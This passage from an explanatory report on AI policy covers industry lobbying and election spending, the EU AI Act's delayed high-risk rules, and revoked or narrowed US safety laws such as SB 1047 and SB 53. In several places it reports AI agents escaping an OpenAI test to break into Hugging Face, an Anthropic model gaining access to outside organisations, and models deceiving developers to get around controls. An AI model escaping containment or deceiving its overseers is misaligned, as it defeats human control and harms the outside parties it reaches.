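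Research reaches lawmakers through those who quote it. Amazon, for example, still cites the superseded estimate of what the GDPR cost companies. The Data Catalyst Institute supported two of the researchers who studied European venture investment. Such funding is a reason to check a study's methods, which anyone can do from the published paper. The same applies to critics of the industry, such as Birhane, whose laboratory receives grants from foundations including MacArthur and Luminate.

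### Campaign money on both sides

Companies and their executives can also try to influence which lawmakers are elected. In the United States, they often do this through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, began in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. It had raised $50.8 million by early 2026, according to official filings cited in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The group gave NOTUS (2026) a higher figure of $125 million, which includes money raised by its affiliates,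 including nonprofit groups.

Its main rival, the Public First network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the network, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, though such a gift may still free other donations for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network.

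By 6 November 2026, groups that favoured stronger rules had spent $44.4 million on the elections and groups that favoured lighter ones had spent $27.9 million, according to figures Gage took from Transformer's tracker. This does not fit the common picture of a rich industry outspending supporters of regulation, partly because some of the industry's money went to groups that favoured stronger rules. A different tracker put the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million.

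| Network | Main supporters | Record in the November 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors and OpenAI's president | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

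### What the November 2026 elections showed

The most expensive fight came earlier, in a June Democratic congressional primary in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not clearly gain an opponent of such laws.

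Afterwards the AI groups became more cautious. A week before the November vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Its largest spending on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

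Supporters of regulation did better, but 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, who gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's results show how much that mattered. It paid for campaigning for candidates from both parties who it hoped would support safety rules. Among those candidates, Gage names four Democrats who won, four Republicans who lost, and one Republican who won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. If Public First's money had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better. The ten defeats that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together sought are also weak evidence that their money was decisive, because most of their targets were Republicans.

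Win rates can also mislead because a group can raise its own by backing candidates who are sure to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI groups modelled themselves on. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Election results may miss the most important effect of campaign money, which is fear. A legislator who has watched a super PAC spend $8 million against Bores may quietly drop a bill. The losses in November probably reduced this fear, especially since some candidates attacked their opponents over their backing from AI money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and plans to take part in the 2028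 elections.

### Public opinion

In a September 2026 survey by the polling firm Verasight, 63 per cent of respondents said AI should slow down and 5 per cent said it should accelerate. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72 per cent said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. So politicians who remove safety rules to speed up AI are probably not following public opinion.

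It is less clear which rules the public wants. Much of the anger in 2026 was about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their area, according to a Gallup poll reported in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Someone who opposes a data centre because of noise or electricity prices may have no opinion on whether its owner should test models for help with biological weapons.

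Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known the next day had records favourable to AI. This is weak evidence that AI affected the results unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. They work for the Center for AI Safety, which had reason to emphasise AI's role in the results, but they still call that role unclear.

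Public opinion can strongly favor one side yet have little effect on the details of a law. An AI company might save millions of dollars if legislators change one definition, so it will pay someone to follow the bill from start to finish. Each voter has much less at stake in that definition and will probably never hear of it. Elections can reverse this advantage when an issue becomes prominent enough. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. For 2020 to 2024, it found only two advertisements by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech.

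### Whether industry influence is capture

Lobbying can be useful because companies know things that governments need to know. A developer can tell officials how long a test takes, how many people are qualified to run it and whether models have learned to cheat on it. Without that information, lawmakers might require a useless test or set an impossible deadline.

A company can choose what to tell lawmakers. It has good reason to describe the cost of a rule in detail but little reason to look for cheaper ways to comply. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding independent research and making lobbying more transparent. Safety requirements can also help, because a duty to report incidents gives officials information a company might not have volunteered.

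Competition between companies provides another check. When Meta and Anthropic disagree about whether it is safe to publish model weights, each has a reason to expose weak points in the other's case. This works only where companies disagree. If they all prefer small fines, for example, no developer argues for the hospital that might lose its records in an AI-driven attack.

The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. On this view, the largest AI developers could use a new regulator to keep rivals out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator partly on these grounds, but it concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to block competitors in recent decades. It also predicts that many other interest groups would pressure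 a regulator.

Anthropic's motives are hard to infer from its proposals. Strict export controls would hold back its Chinese rivals and might also keep dangerous abilities away from hostile governments. A proposal can benefit both the company and the public, so the company's interest in it does not settle whether it is a good one. The same is true of OpenAI's wish for a single national law, which would save it money and might also spare smaller companies some duplicated work.

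Stigler's theory therefore supports deregulation less clearly than opponents of AI rules sometimes suggest. An industry can benefit from having no rule as well as from a rule that shuts out competitors, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were mostly worried about too little regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that fast-moving industries with a few large companies are especially prone to capture, but rejects the conclusion that all regulation is futile. A regulator that by law has its own experts and must publish its dealings with companies would be harder to capture than one that relies on the companies for both advice and evidence.

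## Postponed obligations: the EU AI Act and laws delayed elsewhere

A government that gives way to complaints about a safety rule can postpone the rule instead of repealing it. Postponement is easier to defend because lawmakers can say they still support the rule, and because companies sometimes cannot meet the original deadline. But nobody has to comply until the new date, and lawmakers can use the extra time to weaken the rule or postpone it again.

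The most important postponement so far is of the EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems. In July 2026, days before the rules were due to take effect, the EU delayed them until December 2027.

### The original timetable

The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages. The original Article 113, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, set start dates of 2 February 2025 for the bans on the most harmful practices, 2 August 2025 for the duties on general-purpose models, and 2 August 2026 for most of the rest.

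The EU AI Act defines two kinds of high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems do sensitive jobs that the act lists, such as choosing whom to hire or admit to a school. The others are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for safety parts in August 2027.

Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must assess its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for instance, would have to check whether the software marks down women or older people. Without that duty, a rejected applicant has to rely on existing laws against discrimination and may never learn that the software was biased. The EU has also withdrawn a proposed directive that would have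 made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

### How the delay became law

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to "stop the clock" for two years on both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission replied within days that there would be no pause. In September Draghi, whose report had criticised the burden of EU rules, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. On 19 November the Commission changed course and published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the act.

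Under the proposal, the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The rules for products would apply twelve months after confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the condition and made the latest dates the fixed start dates. This let companies plan around a known date, but the public lost the chance of an earlier start if the standards were ready sooner.

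The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Talks in April failed because the two sides disagreed over products that already have their own safety laws, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June.

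The EU published the amending law on 24 July, which Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes as "at the very last minute". It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. A company that sold hiring software therefore had to decide in the spring whether to pay for compliance work it might not need until the end of the following year.

### What the amendment changed

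The table compares the original act with the final text in the Official Journal, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | Original act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties start on 2 August 2026 | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Duties start on 2 August 2027 | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
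| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August 2026; no delay for newer ones |
| Regulatory sandboxes | At least one in each country by 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Staff training | Companies must ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy | Companies must take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any level |
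| Simplified technical documents | For small and medium-sized companies | Also for "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees |
| Machinery | The act's high-risk rules apply directly | The Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 |
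| AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | Supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | Sole supervisor of most such systems, including those built by sister companies, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines |

The stand-alone systems got sixteen more months to comply, and the products got twelve. Some systems could be exempt for much longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to meet them only if its design changes significantly. The amendment makes clear that if a company has sold even one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

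A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 may go on selling it for years without the required checks for bias, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, this exemption would have covered only programs first sold before August 2026. Software changes often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption, though companies and regulators may disagree about which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

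#### Duties the EU eased

Some of the changes clarify the act without obviously weakening it. The original definition of a "safety component" left companies unsure whether software that just made a machine more convenient to use was high-risk. The new text excludes software used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but still covers it if a failure would endanger health or safety. A program that adjusts the lighting in a lift would probably be excluded, while one that controls the doors would still be covered.

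The training rule became weaker. A bank that uses AI to assess loans must now take steps to help its staff understand the system, but the law does not require those steps to succeed. The Commission had proposed removing the duty from companies altogether, but Parliament and the Council kept part of it.

The change for machinery is harder to judge. Makers of AI-controlled industrial robots will follow one law instead of two, which should save some duplicated work. The new machinery rules must provide protection consistent with the AI Act's, but the Commission has not had to write them yet. If it writes them late or loosely, factory workers will have less protection than the original act would have given them.

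#### Duties and powers the EU added

The new ban mainly targets "nudifier" applications, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image of them. It also covers a general image generator if users can easily and repeatedly get such images from it and its developer has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Reasonable measures include filtering requests, training the model to refuse, and acting on reports of misuse. A developer does not break the law merely because its model could produce the images.

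The rule on marking AI-generated content was delayed by only four months, and only for existing image and text generators. New ones had to add marks that computers can detect from August. Companies' duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot started on time, so banks that welcomed the delay for high-risk systems still had to label their chatbots, as Clancy (2026) noted in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

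The AI Office gained power over systems as well as models. It now supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national regulator supervises a start-up's chatbot built on the same model. The office's inspectors may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The office can charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. National regulators still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and AI that banks provide.

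### Whether missing standards explain the delay

The EU says it delayed the obligations because companies and regulators were not ready. In the amending law, it cites delays in technical standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities, and argues that keeping the August 2026 date would have greatly increased the cost of compliance.

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. Without these standards, a company that sells hiring software has to work out for itself what counts as adequate testing for bias, and may find out years later that a regulator disagrees.

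The standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, when the rest were still unfinished. Companies would therefore have had no harmonised standards to follow on the original start date.

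Each member state was supposed to name a contact point for regulators by August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In many countries, companies might not have known whom to ask about the act. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

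#### The evidence of industry pressure

Critics reply that the EU gave in to business. They can point out that the Commission refused a pause in July 2025 and proposed one four months later. The standards had already missed their first deadline when it refused, so their lateness alone did not persuade it. But the second deadline passed before the Commission proposed the pause, and that could also explain the change, so the timing is consistent with successful lobbying but does not prove it.

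Better evidence comes from changes that don't depend on technical standards, such as the weaker duty to train staff. In the amending law, the EU justified that change by citing the experience of "stakeholders" and the burden on smaller firms. The EU thus gave business complaints as a reason for easing a duty, though this does not show that lobbying was improper or that the complaint was false. The European Parliamentary Research Service also describes the wider package as intended to help businesses innovate, grow and save on administrative costs.

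Companies could still have met the deadline without harmonised standards, but it would have been expensive. The standards are voluntary, so a company may show compliance in another way. The act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to deliver. The duties on general-purpose models started in August 2025 without any harmonised standards, and developers used a code of practice instead. The EU could have tried something similar for high-risk systems.

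It would have been harder, though. The most capable general-purpose models come from a few companies with large legal and technical teams, while high-risk systems come from a much wider range of firms, including ten-person companies. Some of these systems also need approval from outside assessors that governments had yet to authorise. A code of practice would have given those firms more guidance, but governments would still have needed to authorise the assessors.

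Companies probably did not dictate the result, since they got less than they asked for. They wanted a two-year delay and got sixteen months for stand-alone systems and twelve for products. The EU also refused their request to pause the duties on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council restored some of what the Commission had proposed to cut and added the ban on nudifiers.

The evidence therefore supports the official reason for some delay. Late standards could be dealt with by moving the start date, and did not require a weaker training duty or a lasting exemption for products launched during the delay. The EU could have moved the date and still made every product launched after August 2026 comply by the end of 2027.

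#### Objections to the compromise

In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported streamlining the act but called for stronger safeguards for fundamental rights, Mondaq reports. Raposo (2026) thought the amendment did too little for business, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. On this view, a company will face much the same burden in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026.

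Raposo's objection weakens the claim that the EU dismantled its high-risk rules. Most of the duties remain in the text, and preparations continue. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked for comments on a template for assessing how a high-risk system could affect people's rights, and that certain users of these systems must complete the assessment from 2 December 2027.

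The rules could be delayed again if the remaining standards are late in 2027, because companies will be able to make the same argument as before. People from industry also help write the standards, so they have little reason to hurry if late standards delay the law. The Commission's original proposal would have built that weakness into the act. The fixed dates reduce it, provided lawmakers keep to them.

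### General-purpose models kept their dates

The delay did not cover the duties that matter most to frontier developers. Since August 2025 the developer of a general-purpose model has had to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of such models must also test them for severe risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

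The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the act's duties for general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the act's duties and show in their own way that they do. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

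The Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules in the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as the original act had planned. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a developer with €10 billion in annual sales, 3 per cent is €300 million, far above any fine under New York's RAISE Act.

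The AI Office used its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered security, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

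The AI Office then had to deal with the summer's security incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked them for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. In November the Commission sent further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

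Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such incidents. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the central question is whether the act applies to models that escape from a testing environment. If the act's duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market, they might not apply to an unreleased model that attacks a European hospital during a test. Such a ruling would leave a large gap, because companies run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them.

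On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission is therefore using its powers, but it is not yet clear whether it will impose a fine or a ban.

The AI Office may also lack the capacity to enforce the rules. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, which is a small team to check the claims of several companies that release new models every few weeks. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to give the office the means to verify what developers report, including how much computing power they used and how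 their models scored in tests. Without such checks, the obligations may have little effect even if they start on time.

### Delays in Colorado, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Colorado postponed its AI Act and then replaced it. The act, signed in May 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 legislators met in a special session, failed to agree on how to amend it, and moved the date to 30 June 2026.

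In May 2026, before the act's main duties took effect, Colorado's legislators replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system plays a large part in a consequential decision about them, and explain a decision that goes against them. The new law drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments. Governor Polis had criticised the original act since signing it, so the delay may only have given its opponents time to make changes they already wanted.

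South Korea delayed the penalties in its AI law but not the duties. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires companies, among other things, to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of systems used in sensitive areas. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could learn the rules. The EU's year without fines for general-purpose models worked in much the same way. This arrangement lets careless companies put off work that careful ones have to start at once.

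The Korean grace period probably makes little difference to a large developer, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. Orders from regulators and the risk of bad publicity are likely to matter more. The grace period is more useful to a small company, which can correct an honest mistake without losing money it needs for wages.

The United Kingdom postponed the law itself. In July 2024 the Labour government announced that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, and ministers at first expected to publish a bill within months. In June 2025 they delayed it for at least another year, saying they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright.

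This kind of delay is the hardest to measure because there is no text to compare and no missed start date. Britain relies on developers' consent to test their models before release, so Anthropic was free to leave the UK AI Security Institute out of the tests of Mythos 5.1.

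## Rules revoked, vetoed or narrowed

Between 2024 and 2026, AI safety rules in the United States were revoked, vetoed and narrowed, mostly rules on testing the largest models. A postponed rule still has a date for companies to comply, but when a president revokes an order or a governor vetoes a bill, supporters have to win the whole argument again. Lawmakers can also weaken a bill before passing it, which usually attracts less attention than a veto.

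### Biden's reporting order and its revocation

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their training from intruders, who held the models' weights, and what their red-team tests had found. In these tests, people try to make a model misbehave or help with something dangerous. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

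President Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) pointed out that the duty might not affect most AI systems. It was also mild for the companies it did affect, since no model had to pass a test and officials gained no power to stop a release. Until the government issued testing guidance, a company had to hand over the results of relevant tests it had already run, so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no such results to report.

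President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as part of a general cancellation of Biden's policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CIO Dive reported that he considered the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation. Three days later he signed a successor on American leadership in AI, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). In it he described Biden's policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

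Trump did not replace the safety reports. His order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever might hinder American dominance in AI. If they could not cancel a rule immediately, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Trump's order also led to the AI Action Plan.

Trump's order does not identify any model that the reporting duty had delayed. The burden was probably small, since the duty fell on a few large companies and mostly concerned information they already had. The complaint about social agendas fits other parts of Biden's order, which dealt with civil rights, workers and consumer protection. Trump could have cancelled those parts and kept the reports. Critics' one objection to the reports themselves was that Biden had stretched a law meant for defence production. That was a reason to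 ask Congress for clearer authority, though Congress might well have refused.

### The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute shortly after Biden signed his order, placing it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and did not depend on the reporting duty, so they did not end when it did.

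Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He wanted CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. The last task conflicts with testing, because officials who defend American companies abroad may be reluctant to publish bad news about their models.

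After the revocation, CAISI continued to test new models before release, including Claude Opus 4.6. The government mainly lost power over developers that preferred not to cooperate, because no federal rule required a company without an agreement to submit its test results, however dangerous its model.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California nearly enacted a law much stricter than Biden's order. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

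| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some expensive modified versions | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before training | Security against theft and misuse; written safety protocol, with senior staff responsible for it | No separate duty, though large developers must have a published framework |
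| Before release | Test for critical harm; keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests; take reasonable care over safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a report on the model; large developers must summarise their risk assessments; no ban on release |
| Internal use | Same tests and same ban before any use beyond training and evaluation | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months |
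| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and every copy the developer controls | None required |
| Audit | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages | No general duty of care; no damages under the act for harm from a model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
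| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then up to 30 per cent | Up to $1 million per violation |

The ban on unsafe releases was the most important part of SB 1047. A developer would have had to test its model and then decide whether the remaining risk of a critical harm was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on vital infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. If the developer released the model despite an unreasonable risk, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it. Under SB 53, a developer that accurately reports a serious risk can still release the model if its own framework allows it.

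The shutdown duty applied only to copies of a model that the developer controlled, so a company that had published a model's weights did not need a way to switch off copies on other people's computers. The duty would have been most useful for a model that started to misbehave inside the company. The developer would have had to decide in advance, rather than during an emergency, when to shut the model down.

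#### Fines and incident reports

Suppose a company spends $500 million on computing power to train a model and releases it despite an unreasonable risk, and the model then helps someone cripple a hospital network. Under SB 1047, the company could have faced a first fine of up to $50 million, and the attorney general could also have sought damages. Under SB 53, the release itself would not be a violation. The state could fine the company only for a related failure, such as misleading the public or ignoring its own framework, up to $1 million per violation.

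SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because it allows a fine for a missing document even if nobody has been hurt. The percentage fines in SB 1047 would have applied only when a violation had caused harm or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. If a company had failed to publish its protocol, the attorney general could have sought a court order but not one of those fines.

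SB 1047 and SB 53 also define incidents differently. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although it has a separate clause for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which agents escaped from an OpenAI test, caused no reported injuries. SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report it within 72 hours. Under SB 53, the duty to report it could depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to provoke that deception.

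#### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Business groups opposed SB 1047 mainly on the grounds that it would hurt innovation. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". Newsom also mentioned innovation, but he argued mostly that the bill would protect the public poorly.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". As part of this objection, he warned that the state might sacrifice innovation for a rule aimed at the wrong models.

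He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also accepted that California might need its own law if Congress failed to act.

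His objection about use makes sense for harms such as unfair hiring, where a program that ranks applicants needs more scrutiny than one that corrects their spelling. It is weak for biological weapons, because a general chatbot could give the same dangerous instructions whatever use its owner sells it for. His objection about size is stronger, since developers keep getting more capability from less computing power. But SB 1047 would have dealt with part of that problem by creating a nine-member board and requiring the state to update the computing threshold every year from 2027.

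Newsom also cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the evidence-based approach he preferred. Trump revoked the order behind much of that federal work within four months of Newsom's veto. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office complained that the federal government had failed to enact sensible AI policy.

#### Whether SB 53 answered his objections

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the subject. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency about companies' safety practices, reporting of harmful incidents, and attention to marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. SB 53 follows much of this advice,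 so it answered his demand for a law based more firmly on evidence.

SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only large models. It kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A small company with a dangerous specialised model, the case that had worried Newsom, can fall outside SB 53 just as it would have fallen outside SB 1047. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. State officials must suggest updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

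SB 53 also takes no more account of how people use a model than SB 1047 did. It differs mainly in requiring less of developers, which fits the objection about innovation better than the objection about safety. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (California Governor's Office, 2025) reports Newsom saying that California could protect its communities while the AI industry thrived, and that the law "strikes that balance."

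Newsom's decision to accept a threshold in SB 53 that he had rejected in SB 1047 has a reasonable defence. A law that forbids unsafe releases implies that the state has the danger under control, so a gap in it may mislead people more than a gap in a law that only requires disclosure. Newsom may have seen it this way, though he did not give this explanation when he signed SB 53.

Legislators weakened SB 53 further before it reached the governor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor", listed changes made in response to opponents. Legislators dropped audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law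 covered. The committee recorded Anthropic as a supporter and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, as an opponent.

Some of the cuts made the law clearer. For example, an earlier draft might have counted a fall in a company's share price as catastrophic damage, and legislators excluded it. It is harder to identify a problem that lowering the fine fixed, because the original $10 million maximum was already only 2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the new revenue threshold.

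### New York follows California twice

New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025, nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The act's release ban, test records and 72-hour deadline resembled those in SB 1047, and it used identical wording for models that act without a user's request. Its maximum fines equaled those SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train.

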